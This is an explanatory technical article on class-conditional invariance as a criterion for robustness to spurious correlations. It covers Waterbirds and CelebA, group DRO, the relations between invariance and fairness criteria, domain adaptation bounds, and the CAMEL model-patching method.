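# Making features independent of subgroup within each class, as a test of robustness to spurious correlations

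## What the condition says and what it guarantees

In machine learning, a correlation between an example's label and some other property of the example is spurious if it holds in the training data but may weaken or disappear once the model is in use. A classifier that relies on such a correlation can be accurate on average and still fail on examples that break the pattern. One proposed criterion for robustness to this failure, class-conditional invariance, requires the model's features to have the same distribution within each class, whatever the value of the other property.

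The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, so a model could classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

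X is the image, Y is the label (the type of bird), and A is the attribute that predictions should not depend on (the background). Examples with the same value of A form a subgroup, such as all birds on land. Examples with the same values of both A and Y form a group, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives the sizes of the four training groups and the test accuracies that *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) reports for an image network with ordinary training.

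| Group | Training images | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 98.92% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 75.12% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.71% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 94.95% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, here 72.71%. CelebA, the other benchmark common in this literature, contains celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and sex as the attribute. Its training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*).

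Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute little more than 1% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model on the weighted examples.

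In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that switching from ERM to group DRO did not by itself improve worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, which was 41.1% with both objectives. Their network fitted nearly every training image, including those from rare groups, so the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 37.8% and 21.3% for ERM. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lists higher CelebA results of 88.9% for group DRO and 92.3% for DKT, a method that transfers feature statistics between groups.

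Class-conditional invariance directly constrains the features, while group DRO acts only on losses. A model can therefore do well on the group DRO objective even when its features differ between subgroups.

### Three equivalent forms

A neural classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns the input X into a vector of numbers, the representation Φ, and a final classifier h, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into a prediction Ŷ = h(Φ). Class-conditional invariance is the requirement that Φ be independent of A given Y. Written out, for every class y and any two subgroups a and a′,

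P(Φ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Φ | Y = y, A = a′).

In Waterbirds, the feature vectors of waterbirds on land should look like a sample from the same distribution as those of waterbirds on water. The features of waterbirds and landbirds may differ as much as they like. (Marginal invariance, under which Φ is independent of A with all classes pooled, is a different requirement.)

One way to check the equality directly is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference in mean between the two distributions over all functions of norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel generates.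 For a sample of vectors u from one distribution and v from the other, the square has a simple estimate:

MMD² ≈ mean of k(u, u′) + mean of k(v, v′) − 2 × mean of k(u, v),

where u and u′ are different members of the same sample, and likewise v and v′. If both samples come from one distribution, vectors are on average as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms cancel. The converse needs a suitable kernel. The Gaussian one qualifies, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes: MMD is then a true metric, and so it is zero only when the distributions are equal. To test class-conditional invariance one computes MMD between subgroups separately in each class. Adding the result to the training loss turns the test into a penalty. Rare groups make this awkward, since a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains on average one or two waterbirds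 on land, and the estimate needs at least two.

The same condition has a form in information theory. The conditional mutual information

I(Φ; A | Y) = H(A | Y) − H(A | Φ, Y)

is the amount by which the features reduce uncertainty about the subgroup (H, the entropy) for someone who already knows the class. It is zero exactly when the condition holds. To estimate it, one trains an auxiliary classifier to predict A from Φ and Y. Goel and colleagues show that the performance of this classifier gives a lower bound on the information: its log loss cannot fall below H(A | Φ, Y), so subtracting that loss from H(A | Y) can only understate the true value. A high estimate therefore proves a violation, whereas a low one may just mean that the auxiliary classifier was weak. The scale also depends on the data. With 5% of each class on the unusual background, as in the Waterbirds training set, I(Φ; A |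 Y) cannot exceed about 0.29 bits even if the features reveal the background perfectly. On the balanced test set the ceiling is 1 bit.

Total variation distance does not depend on subgroup sizes in this way. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe it as the largest difference that any yes-or-no rule applied to a feature vector can show in how often it gives "yes" in the two subgroups. The condition holds when this distance is zero within every class. The distance is again estimated with a classifier that predicts the subgroup. For two subgroups of equal size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + distance)/2, so 50% accuracy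 corresponds to a distance of zero and 100% to a distance of one. Apart from sampling error, any trained classifier gives a lower bound on the distance.

### From equal features to equal accuracy

The guarantee takes a few lines. Fix a class y, and let C be the set of feature vectors that h assigns to y. The accuracy on class y in subgroup a is

acc(y, a) = P(Φ ∈ C | Y = y, A = a).

Under class-conditional invariance, the right-hand side is the same for every a. All subgroups of a class then have the same accuracy, acc(y), so the worst-group accuracy is the smallest acc(y), the accuracy on the worst class. For example, if a model met the condition and classified 95% of landbirds and 90% of waterbirds correctly, its accuracy on waterbirds would be 90% both on land and on water, and its worst-group accuracy would be 90%.

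The argument holds for any h whose only input is Φ, including a linear layer, a decision tree, or even a rule designed to treat the subgroups differently. Madras and colleagues had in mind an organization that sells representations of its data without knowing what the buyers will predict or whether they mean to discriminate.

When applied to predictions instead of features, the condition is a well-known fairness criterion called equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as the independence of Ŷ and A given Y. With two classes, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across subgroups. For example, a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay must predict repayment at the same rate in every subgroup among those who do repay, and likewise among those who default. A perfect predictor always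 meets the criterion. Anyone with the labels, predictions and subgroups can check it without access to the model. Features that satisfy class-conditional invariance give equalized odds for every classifier on top of them, but predictions can also satisfy equalized odds when the features violate the condition. This can happen when one coordinate of Φ records the background and h gives that coordinate no weight.

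The guarantee also survives a change in the spurious correlation. Let R(y, a) be the average loss in the group with class y and subgroup a. The loss over a whole population is

R = Σ_y P(y) Σ_a P(a | y) R(y, a).

If features have the same distribution in every subgroup of a class, R(y, a) is the same for every a. The weights P(a | y) sum to one, so they drop out of the loss. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves that the loss stays fixed when P(A | Y) changes and P(Y) does not. Worst-group accuracy is even more robust because it does not depend on P(Y).

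Both statements assume that P(X | Y, A), the distribution of inputs within each combination of class and subgroup, stays the same between training and use. Makar and D'Amour justify this by considering only anti-causal data, in which the label causes the input. In their example of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the disease looks the same on a woman's scan even if the share of women among pneumonia patients rises. They also assume that every combination of class and subgroup that occurs in use also occurs in training, so the guarantee does not cover a subgroup absent from the training data.

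Features that have the same distribution across the groups in a class may no longer do so if the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority groups of Waterbirds, and most of the training methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy.

Trained networks will rarely meet the condition exactly, so it matters what an approximate version is worth. Suppose that the total variation distance between two subgroups of a class is at most ε. The set C of feature vectors that h assigns to the correct class is one of the events over which that distance takes its maximum. Hence

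|acc(y, a) − acc(y, a′)| ≤ ε.

Madras and colleagues give the corresponding bound for equalized odds. The gaps between subgroups in the two error rates add up to at most the sum of the distances between the subgroups' feature distributions in the two classes. If subgroup accuracies within a class differ by at most ε, the worst subgroup's accuracy is at most ε below the class accuracy, because the class accuracy is a weighted average over the subgroups.

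The inequality also turns a measured accuracy gap into a lower bound on how much the features depend on the subgroup. In the table above, the accuracy gap between backgrounds is 23.8 points for landbirds and 22.2 points for waterbirds, so the features of those ERM models must have a total variation distance between backgrounds of at least about 0.24 among landbirds and 0.22 among waterbirds. A shift in P(A | Y) changes accuracy within a class in proportion to the gap. Moving the share of landbirds on water from 5% to 50% would lower accuracy on landbirds by 0.45 × 23.8, or 10.7 points.

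All three measures are zero under the same condition, but small values of the other two are harder to interpret. A small MMD limits how much smooth functions of the features can differ between subgroups, but a classifier with a sharp decision boundary may use a difference that barely affects the MMD. Pinsker's inequality converts mutual information into a bound on total variation distance, but even a small value allows a sizeable gap. In a class with two equal subgroups, 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) allows a total variation distance of up to 0.14, and so an accuracy gap of up to 14 points.

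### Equal accuracy can be equally bad

The condition sets no lower bound on acc(y). A representation that maps every image to the same vector has the same distribution in all subgroups, so the mutual information, the total variation distance and the MMD are all zero, and the condition holds perfectly. A classifier on top of it has to give every image the same label. If that label is "landbird", accuracy is 100% in both landbird groups and 0% in both waterbird groups. Worst-group accuracy is then zero, although the model correctly classifies the 77% of Waterbirds training images that show landbirds. Hardt and colleagues similarly observe that a constant predictor trivially satisfies equalized odds.

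Any method that enforces the condition therefore needs something else to keep the classes apart. The classification loss partly does this, and some methods add another term. Surner and colleagues train on pairs of images that differ only in the attribute, and they penalize differences within each pair. Mapping every image to the same point would minimize this penalty, so they also penalize examples of different classes that are closer together than a fixed margin.

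*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) combines alignment within each class with the balanced error rate, the sum of the error rates in the two classes. When equalized odds holds, the error in each subgroup is a weighted average of the same two class error rates, so it cannot exceed their sum. Error rates of 5% and 10% would cap the error in every subgroup at 15%. The sum is 100% for the constant representation, so it places no limit on the error in any subgroup.

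## How it differs from independence of the subgroup overall

Marginal invariance drops the class from the condition and compares whole subgroups:

P(Φ | A = a) = P(Φ | A = a′).

When classes and subgroups are correlated, making features independent of subgroup overall conflicts with making them independent of subgroup within each class. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes overall independence as the usual target of attempts to remove demographic information from models.

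Take 1,000 images from a variant of Waterbirds in which half of the birds are waterbirds (Y = 1), half of the backgrounds are water (A = 1), and the background matches the bird in 95% of images.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

Suppose a model recognizes every bird and its only feature is the bird type, so Φ = Ŷ = Y. The feature is constant within each class, so class-conditional invariance holds. Marginal invariance fails because the model predicts "waterbird" for 95% of the images on water and 5% of those on land. The total variation distance between the feature's distributions in the two subgroups is 0.90. Someone who saw only this feature could guess the background correctly 95% of the time, even though the model has learned nothing about backgrounds.

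A common check for shortcuts is to train a second classifier to predict the subgroup from the features. When subgroup and class are correlated, even a model whose features encode only the class fails this check, because knowing the class helps predict the subgroup. The model passes if the second classifier is trained and tested within one class at a time.

### The cost of equal prediction rates

If Φ is independent of A, so is every prediction computed from it. The fairness literature calls this property demographic parity. In the example, a model with demographic parity has to predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, although waterbirds make up 95% of one subgroup and 5% of the other. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives a lower bound on the resulting errors.

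Let err(a) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) be the error rate in subgroup a. The predicted share of waterbirds in a subgroup can differ from the true share only because of errors, so

|P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)| ≤ err(a).

The triangle inequality then links the true shares in the two subgroups by way of the predicted ones:

|P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)| ≤ err(1) + |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)| + err(0).

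Under demographic parity the middle term is zero, which leaves

err(0) + err(1) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)| = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

At least one subgroup therefore has an error rate of 45% or more. If the prediction rates differ by δ, the lower bound on the sum of the two subgroups' error rates falls to 0.90 − δ. For the perfect predictor, δ is 0.90, so the bound is zero.

The theorem assumes a binary label and compares two subgroups. It makes no assumptions about how the inputs arise, how the model was trained or how much data there was, and it holds even if the classifier receives A as an input.

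A model can reach the bound in the example by predicting "waterbird" for 250 images on each background, mislabeling only 225 waterbirds on water and 225 landbirds on land. Its error rate is then 45% on both backgrounds, and its accuracy is 100% in the two small groups and 250/475, or 52.6%, in the two large ones. It can also reach the bound by labeling every image on water correctly and making all its errors on land, where the error rate would be 90%.

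No model with demographic parity can have a worst-group accuracy above 52.6% on these data. If accuracy is at least w in every group, the model predicts "waterbird" for at least 0.95w of the images on water and at most 0.05 + 0.95(1 − w) of those on land. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal, which is possible only if w ≤ 1/1.9 = 52.6%.

In the actual Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images on water and 1.6% of those on land, so the two error rates would add up to at least 0.84. On the balanced test set, the bound is zero.

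In a 2019 experiment, Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, a difference of 0.197. With a strong penalty for features that reveal sex, the gap in prediction rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The rise is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem's lower bound on that sum for the penalized network is only 0.197 − 0.028 = 0.169. The sum was already higher than that without the penalty, so the bound cannot account for the rise.

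### When both conditions can hold

With two classes, features can meet both conditions only if A is independent of Y or Φ carries no information about Y. To prove this, let p(a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a), and let B be any set of feature vectors. Under class-conditional invariance, the law of total probability gives

P(Φ ∈ B | A = a) = p(a) P(Φ ∈ B | Y = 1) + (1 − p(a)) P(Φ ∈ B | Y = 0).

On the right, only p(a) depends on the subgroup. Subtracting the same equation for another subgroup a′ gives

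P(Φ ∈ B | A = a) − P(Φ ∈ B | A = a′) = (p(a) − p(a′)) × [P(Φ ∈ B | Y = 1) − P(Φ ∈ B | Y = 0)].

Marginal invariance makes the left side zero for every B. If p(a) and p(a′) differ for some pair of subgroups, the bracket must be zero for every B, so the features have the same distribution in both classes. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) gives this argument for predictions. The proof works for any number of subgroups, but it assumes two classes and exact independence.

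The equation also shows how large the conflict is. When class-conditional invariance holds in the example, the total variation distance between the backgrounds is 0.90 times the distance between the classes. If a feature records the correct bird type for 90% of the images in every group, the distance is 0.80 between the classes and 0.72 between the backgrounds, and both distances increase as the feature becomes more accurate.

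With three classes, the conclusion can fail. Let Φ be 0 for the first class, 1 for the second, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the third. Suppose the classes make up 40%, 40% and 20% of one subgroup and 20%, 20% and 60% of the other. Φ is then 0 half the time in both subgroups, and both conditions hold, although Φ separates the first two classes perfectly. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) excludes such cases by assuming that the feature distributions of the classes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Features that separate all classes perfectly satisfy this assumption.

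Parikh and colleagues measured the conflict on several datasets, including five tabular ones. To widen the difference between subgroups, they removed half of the positive examples from the subgroup with the smaller share of them. They report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives their results for the Dutch dataset.

| Training | AUROC | Gap in prediction rates | Gap in equalized odds |
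|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Marginal matching | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Class-conditional matching | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The pattern was less clear on the other datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, marginal matching also narrowed the gap in equalized odds, from 0.15 to 0.11. On Communities & Crime, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 rows to match, class-conditional matching widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods achieved exact invariance, so the theorems apply only approximately.

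Unlike class-conditional invariance, marginal invariance can also break down when the class shares P(Y | A) change, because they affect the pooled distribution of features. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which both subgroups had the same share of positives, and then evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal shares. With marginal matching, the gap in prediction rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional matching, the gap in equalized odds went from 0.05 to 0.03. (Reweighting the training data until A and Y are independent removes the conflict on the reweighted data.)

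### A third condition: the same features imply the same label

One can also require Y to be independent of A given Φ:

P(Y | Φ, A) = P(Y | Φ).

A given feature vector then implies the same class probabilities in every subgroup. The fairness literature calls this sufficiency. *Fairness and machine learning*, a standard textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, covers it alongside the other two conditions.

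Mutual information puts all three on one scale. Expanding I(A; Φ, Y), the information that features and label together carry about the subgroup, in two different orders gives

I(Φ; A) + I(Y; A | Φ) = I(Φ; A | Y) + I(Y; A).

The terms on the left measure violations of marginal invariance and sufficiency, and the first term on the right measures violations of class-conditional invariance. The last term depends only on the data. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021), which derives closely related formulas, calls it the legacy term. In the example it is 0.714 bits, so the violations of marginal invariance and sufficiency add up to at least that much, and no features can satisfy both.

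| Φ | Class-conditional: I(Φ; A given Y) | Marginal: I(Φ; A) | Sufficiency: I(Y; A given Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, always correct | 0 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Bird type, 90% correct in every group | 0 | 0.416 | 0.298 |
| Background | 0.286 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.714 |
| "Waterbird" for 250 images per background | 0.045 | 0 | 0.758 |

The feature that is 90% correct violates sufficiency because waterbirds are common on water and rare on land. When it indicates a waterbird, the image shows one 99.4% of the time on water but only 32.1% of the time on land. A classifier that sees both this feature and the background, and maximizes average accuracy, will therefore ignore the feature and predict from the background alone. Its predictions will be correct for 95% of all images but for none in the two small groups, whereas predicting from the bird feature is correct for 90% of images in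 every group.

Class-conditional invariance and sufficiency both hold in the first row because the feature determines the label exactly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that only a perfect score can satisfy both when the subgroups have different class shares. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves a version for any number of classes. This version assumes that A and Y are dependent and that there is at least one label the model sometimes predicts for members of every true class. The second assumption rules out a perfect predictor.

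The background row shows that a purely spurious feature can satisfy sufficiency, because once Φ reveals the background, A adds no further information about Y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions, instead of subgroups. The aim is to find features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that E[Y | Φ] is the same in every environment, wherever the feature distributions overlap.

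Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images in one environment and 85% in another, with both classes equally common in each. An image with a water background then shows a waterbird with probability 0.95 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second, so the background fails the test. Both bird-type features in the table pass.

IRMv1, the practical version of the method, relaxes this goal. It fixes the final classifier as multiplication by 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that factor. A zero gradient means slightly rescaling the model's output would not reduce the loss, which is a much weaker condition than being optimal among all classifiers.

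In a 2019 test on handwritten digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label, the method reached 66.9% accuracy in a new environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a network that saw no colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that class-conditional matching across environments could in principle have worked equally well, because the digit shapes and class shares were the same in every environment. It would fail if the mix of digits changed. Which condition is appropriate depends partly on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

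### From marginal to class-conditional matching in domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled examples in a source domain and must work in a target domain, which often has no labels. The domain takes the place of A. Without target labels, one cannot directly match features within each class, and early methods matched the overall distribution of features across the two domains instead.

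Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train a domain classifier to tell source features from target features. They insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and this classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the feature extractor learns to make the domains indistinguishable while a label classifier learns from the source examples. They justify the method with an earlier theorem that bounds the target error, apart from sampling terms, by the sum of the source error, a distance between the domains and a term β. β is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the chosen family can achieve on both domains. The training method reduces the first two terms but does nothing to keep β small.

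Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that matching the overall feature distributions can fail badly even when the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either. If the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, the two feature distributions coincide but the labels are reversed, so the source and target error rates of any classifier using these features add up to 1.

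Both domains in this counterexample have equal class shares. For domains with different shares, Zhao and colleagues prove the lower bound

err(source) + err(target) ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Φ))².

Here d(Y) is the distance between the domains' label distributions, and d(Φ) is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are measured by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that the labels are binary, that the input fully determines them, and that d(Y) ≥ d(Φ). In the bird example, if the two backgrounds are the domains and the features are marginally invariant, the bound is 0.36, much weaker than Zhao and Gordon's 0.90.

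The sharper bound also corrects a figure in the paper on invariant risk minimization. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source domain with 50% positive examples and a target domain with 90%, and say a marginally matched classifier can reach at most 20% accuracy on the target. If the classifier makes no errors on the source, the sharper bound allows a target accuracy of up to 60%.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace marginal matching with generalized label shift, their name for class-conditional invariance with the domain as the attribute. They prove that, under this condition, the two domains' error rates sum to at most twice the largest error rate of any class in the source domain. The theorem assumes exact invariance but holds for any number of classes and any classifier on top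 of the features. For the bird feature that is 90% correct, the sum is at most 20%, whereas marginal invariance would force it to be at least 90%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues work without target labels by weighting each source example by the ratio of its class's share in the target domain to its share in the source domain, and then matching the weighted source features to the target features. Generalized label shift implies that the weighted source features and the target features have the same distribution. The converse requires a further assumption, for example that each class occupies its own region of feature space, the same one in both domains. The class shares of the target domain are unknown, so they estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix on source data and its predictions on target data. This estimate is exact if generalized label shift holds and the confusion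 matrix is invertible. Generalized label shift usually does not hold early in training, and they have no proof that the weights converge to the true ones.

In their 2020 experiments, the weights helped most where the theory predicts they should. On two digit-recognition tasks with fairly balanced classes, they raised the average accuracy of Ganin and colleagues' method from 93.2% to 94.9%. When the source data kept only 30% of the examples from half of the classes, the unweighted method's accuracy fell to 83.2%, and the weights raised it by 9.3 points.

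## Model patching: adversarial training against generated counterparts

When every training example has a class label and a subgroup label, one can directly match the features of different subgroups within each class. Researchers usually do this by training a discriminator, a second network that predicts the subgroup from the features, while the encoder (the feature extractor) learns to make that prediction fail. Goel and colleagues argue that such training can leave subgroup information in the features. Their method, CAMEL, generates a counterpart of each image in the other subgroup and penalizes the classifier for treating the two versions differently. In their 2020 experiments they estimated both subgroup information and worst-group accuracy, so one can check whether models that retain less subgroup information are more accurate on their worst group.

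### One discriminator per class

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train a separate discriminator for each class. Their subgroups are domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and they want high accuracy in a domain that is absent from training. In each step, the encoder turns a batch of images into feature vectors, and a label classifier predicts each image's class from its vector. Each vector also goes to the discriminator for its true class, which outputs a probability for every domain. Training updates each discriminator to lower its log loss, and updates the encoder to lower the classification loss and raise the discriminators' loss, using the same gradient reversal layer as Ganin and colleagues.

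Li and colleagues prove that this contest has the right optimum. For a fixed encoder, the best discriminator for class y gives domain a the probability

P(Φ | Y = y, A = a) / Σ_a′ P(Φ | Y = y, A = a′).

With this discriminator, the encoder's objective is a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains' feature distributions in class y. That divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal. The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function and reaches its optimum before each encoder update. In practice, both are finite networks that take small training steps in turn.

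A discriminator for a rare class may also overfit its few examples. Li and colleagues therefore add a discriminator that covers all classes. They weight the examples so that every class has the same share in every domain, which keeps the two penalties from conflicting.

In 2018 they tested the parts separately on PACS, a dataset with four image styles, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy across the four test styles was 65.3% with ordinary training, 67.6% with a single unweighted discriminator and 69.3% with one discriminator per class. On rotated digits, the single discriminator did slightly better than the per-class discriminators (87.4% against 86.7%).

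In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) have no labels in the target domain, so they give the discriminator the classifier's predictions instead of the true classes. The discriminator's input is the products of each feature with each predicted class probability. But the predictions are a function of the features, and *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that, with unlimited discriminators and the same classifier in both domains, this method has the same objective as adversarial training without conditioning. Goel and colleagues list the methods of Ganin, Li and Long as class-conditional, but only Li's uses the true class.

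### Why a discriminator at chance proves little

Subtracting a discriminator's log loss from H(A | Y) gives only a lower bound on I(Φ; A | Y). Goel and colleagues point out that adversarial training lowers this bound, but I(Φ; A | Y) itself can stay high.

Suppose one class has two subgroups of equal size, and Φ consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two numbers always have the same sign in one subgroup and opposite signs in the other. A discriminator that applies logistic regression to the two numbers can do no better than assign each subgroup a probability of 50%. Its log loss is 1 bit, so the lower bound on the information is zero. But the product of the two numbers determines the subgroup, so the true information is 1 bit.

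An encoder can therefore succeed either by discarding the subgroup information or by storing it in a form that the current discriminator misses. Long and colleagues also warn that a fully confused discriminator does not guarantee identical distributions. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary that worked on all ages pooled. A separate classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes that the adversary was meant to remove from the features.

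### How CAMEL works

CAMEL first learns to translate images between the subgroups of a class, using CycleGAN, a generative model that needs no paired examples. One generator turns images of waterbirds on land into waterbirds on water, and another does the reverse. For each direction, a discriminator compares the results with real images. One further loss penalizes differences between an original image and the version translated there and back, and another penalizes changes to an image that already belongs to the target subgroup. Goel and colleagues train a separate CycleGAN for each class, on as few as 56 images per subgroup.

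Every training image x then has two generated versions, x₀ and x₁, one in each subgroup. Let f(x) be the classifier's class probabilities for x, and let m be the average of f(x₀) and f(x₁). The self-consistency loss is

½ KL(f(x₀) ‖ m) + ½ KL(f(x₁) ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two versions receive the same prediction. The translation-consistency loss, KL(f(x) ‖ m), ties the prediction for the real image to the average for the generated ones. For example, suppose the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the real image and its version on water, but 0.5 for its version on land. The two losses are then 0.10 and 0.12 nats, and CAMEL penalizes their average.

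Goel, Gu and colleagues explain in *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation* that they do not simply add the generated images to the training set, because generators leave artifacts that can distort the class. Both x₀ and x₁ are generated, so a difference between the model's predictions for them is less likely to come from artifacts alone.

CAMEL also changes the main objective. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, whereas CAMEL minimizes the average over classes of the worst subgroup loss in each class. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4 for the two landbird groups and 0.2 and 0.9 for the two waterbird groups, group DRO minimizes the 0.9 and CAMEL minimizes the average of 0.4 and 0.9. The full loss is this class-wise robust loss plus λ times the consistency penalty.

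### Coupled sets

The theory behind CAMEL assumes that every example has a counterpart in each subgroup of its class. Goel and colleagues call an example and its counterparts a coupled set. The set has one example per subgroup, all equally probable and with the same class features. For instance, a particular gull on water and the same gull on land form a coupled set. Object-level matching in domain generalization pairs examples on the same principle. CAMEL aims to learn features that are independent of A given K, where K is the coupled set an example belongs to.

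This condition is stronger than class-conditional invariance. K determines the class, and within a class K is independent of A. Expanding I(A; Φ, K | Y) in two orders then gives

I(Φ; A | K) = I(Φ; A | Y) + I(K; A | Φ, Y).

The last term cannot be negative, so if the left side is zero, I(Φ; A | Y) is zero too.

Class-conditional invariance does not imply invariance within coupled sets. Suppose half of all waterbirds are gulls and half are pelicans, on both backgrounds, and a feature is 1 for gulls on water and pelicans on land and 0 otherwise. The feature is 1 half the time on each background, so class-conditional invariance holds, yet its value flips whenever a bird changes background. A classifier that is correct only when the feature is 1 is 50% accurate on both backgrounds. If gulls later make up 90% of waterbirds on both backgrounds, its accuracy becomes 90% on water and 10% on land.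 Invariance within coupled sets rules out this gap. As long as the mix of species stays fixed, though, class-conditional invariance is enough to equalize accuracy.

Goel and colleagues prove an upper bound for the stronger condition, which is what adversarial training lacks. For predictions, I(Ŷ; A | K) equals the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions for the members of a coupled set. The square root of this divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so one can go from a real image to its generated version, across to the generated version in the other subgroup, and from there to the real counterpart. With two subgroups this gives

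I(Ŷ; A | K) ≤ average of (√L_s + √G₀ + √G₁)²,

where L_s is the self-consistency loss and G₀ and G₁ measure how far the generated images are from the real ones in each subgroup.

The bound is of limited use. It covers only predictions, so features may still reveal the subgroup. It also defines G₀ and G₁ through a discriminator that receives a real image together with its generated version. An unrestricted discriminator can separate the two if they differ in even one pixel. The bound is then at least log 2, which the bounded quantity cannot exceed anyway when there are two equally common subgroups. The experiments used the standard CycleGAN losses, which are not the quantities in the theorem. Finally, Goel and colleagues note that the assumption of equally probable counterparts fails on the training data, where some subgroups are rare. They intend the assumption for a test population with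 equally common subgroups.

### The digit experiment

The main test of the link between information and accuracy is to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. In training, 99% of the even digits are clean and 99% of the odd ones have a zigzag corruption, but the test groups are about equal in size. Goel and colleagues estimated I(Φ; A | Y) with auxiliary classifiers on the final feature layer.

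| Training | Estimated I(Φ; A given Y), nats | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.67 | 71.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.69 | 69.3% |
| Class-conditional adversarial | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 93.3% |
| CAMEL | 0.02 | 97.8% |

(The average accuracy given for CAMEL, 97.55%, is lower than its accuracy in each of the four groups, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

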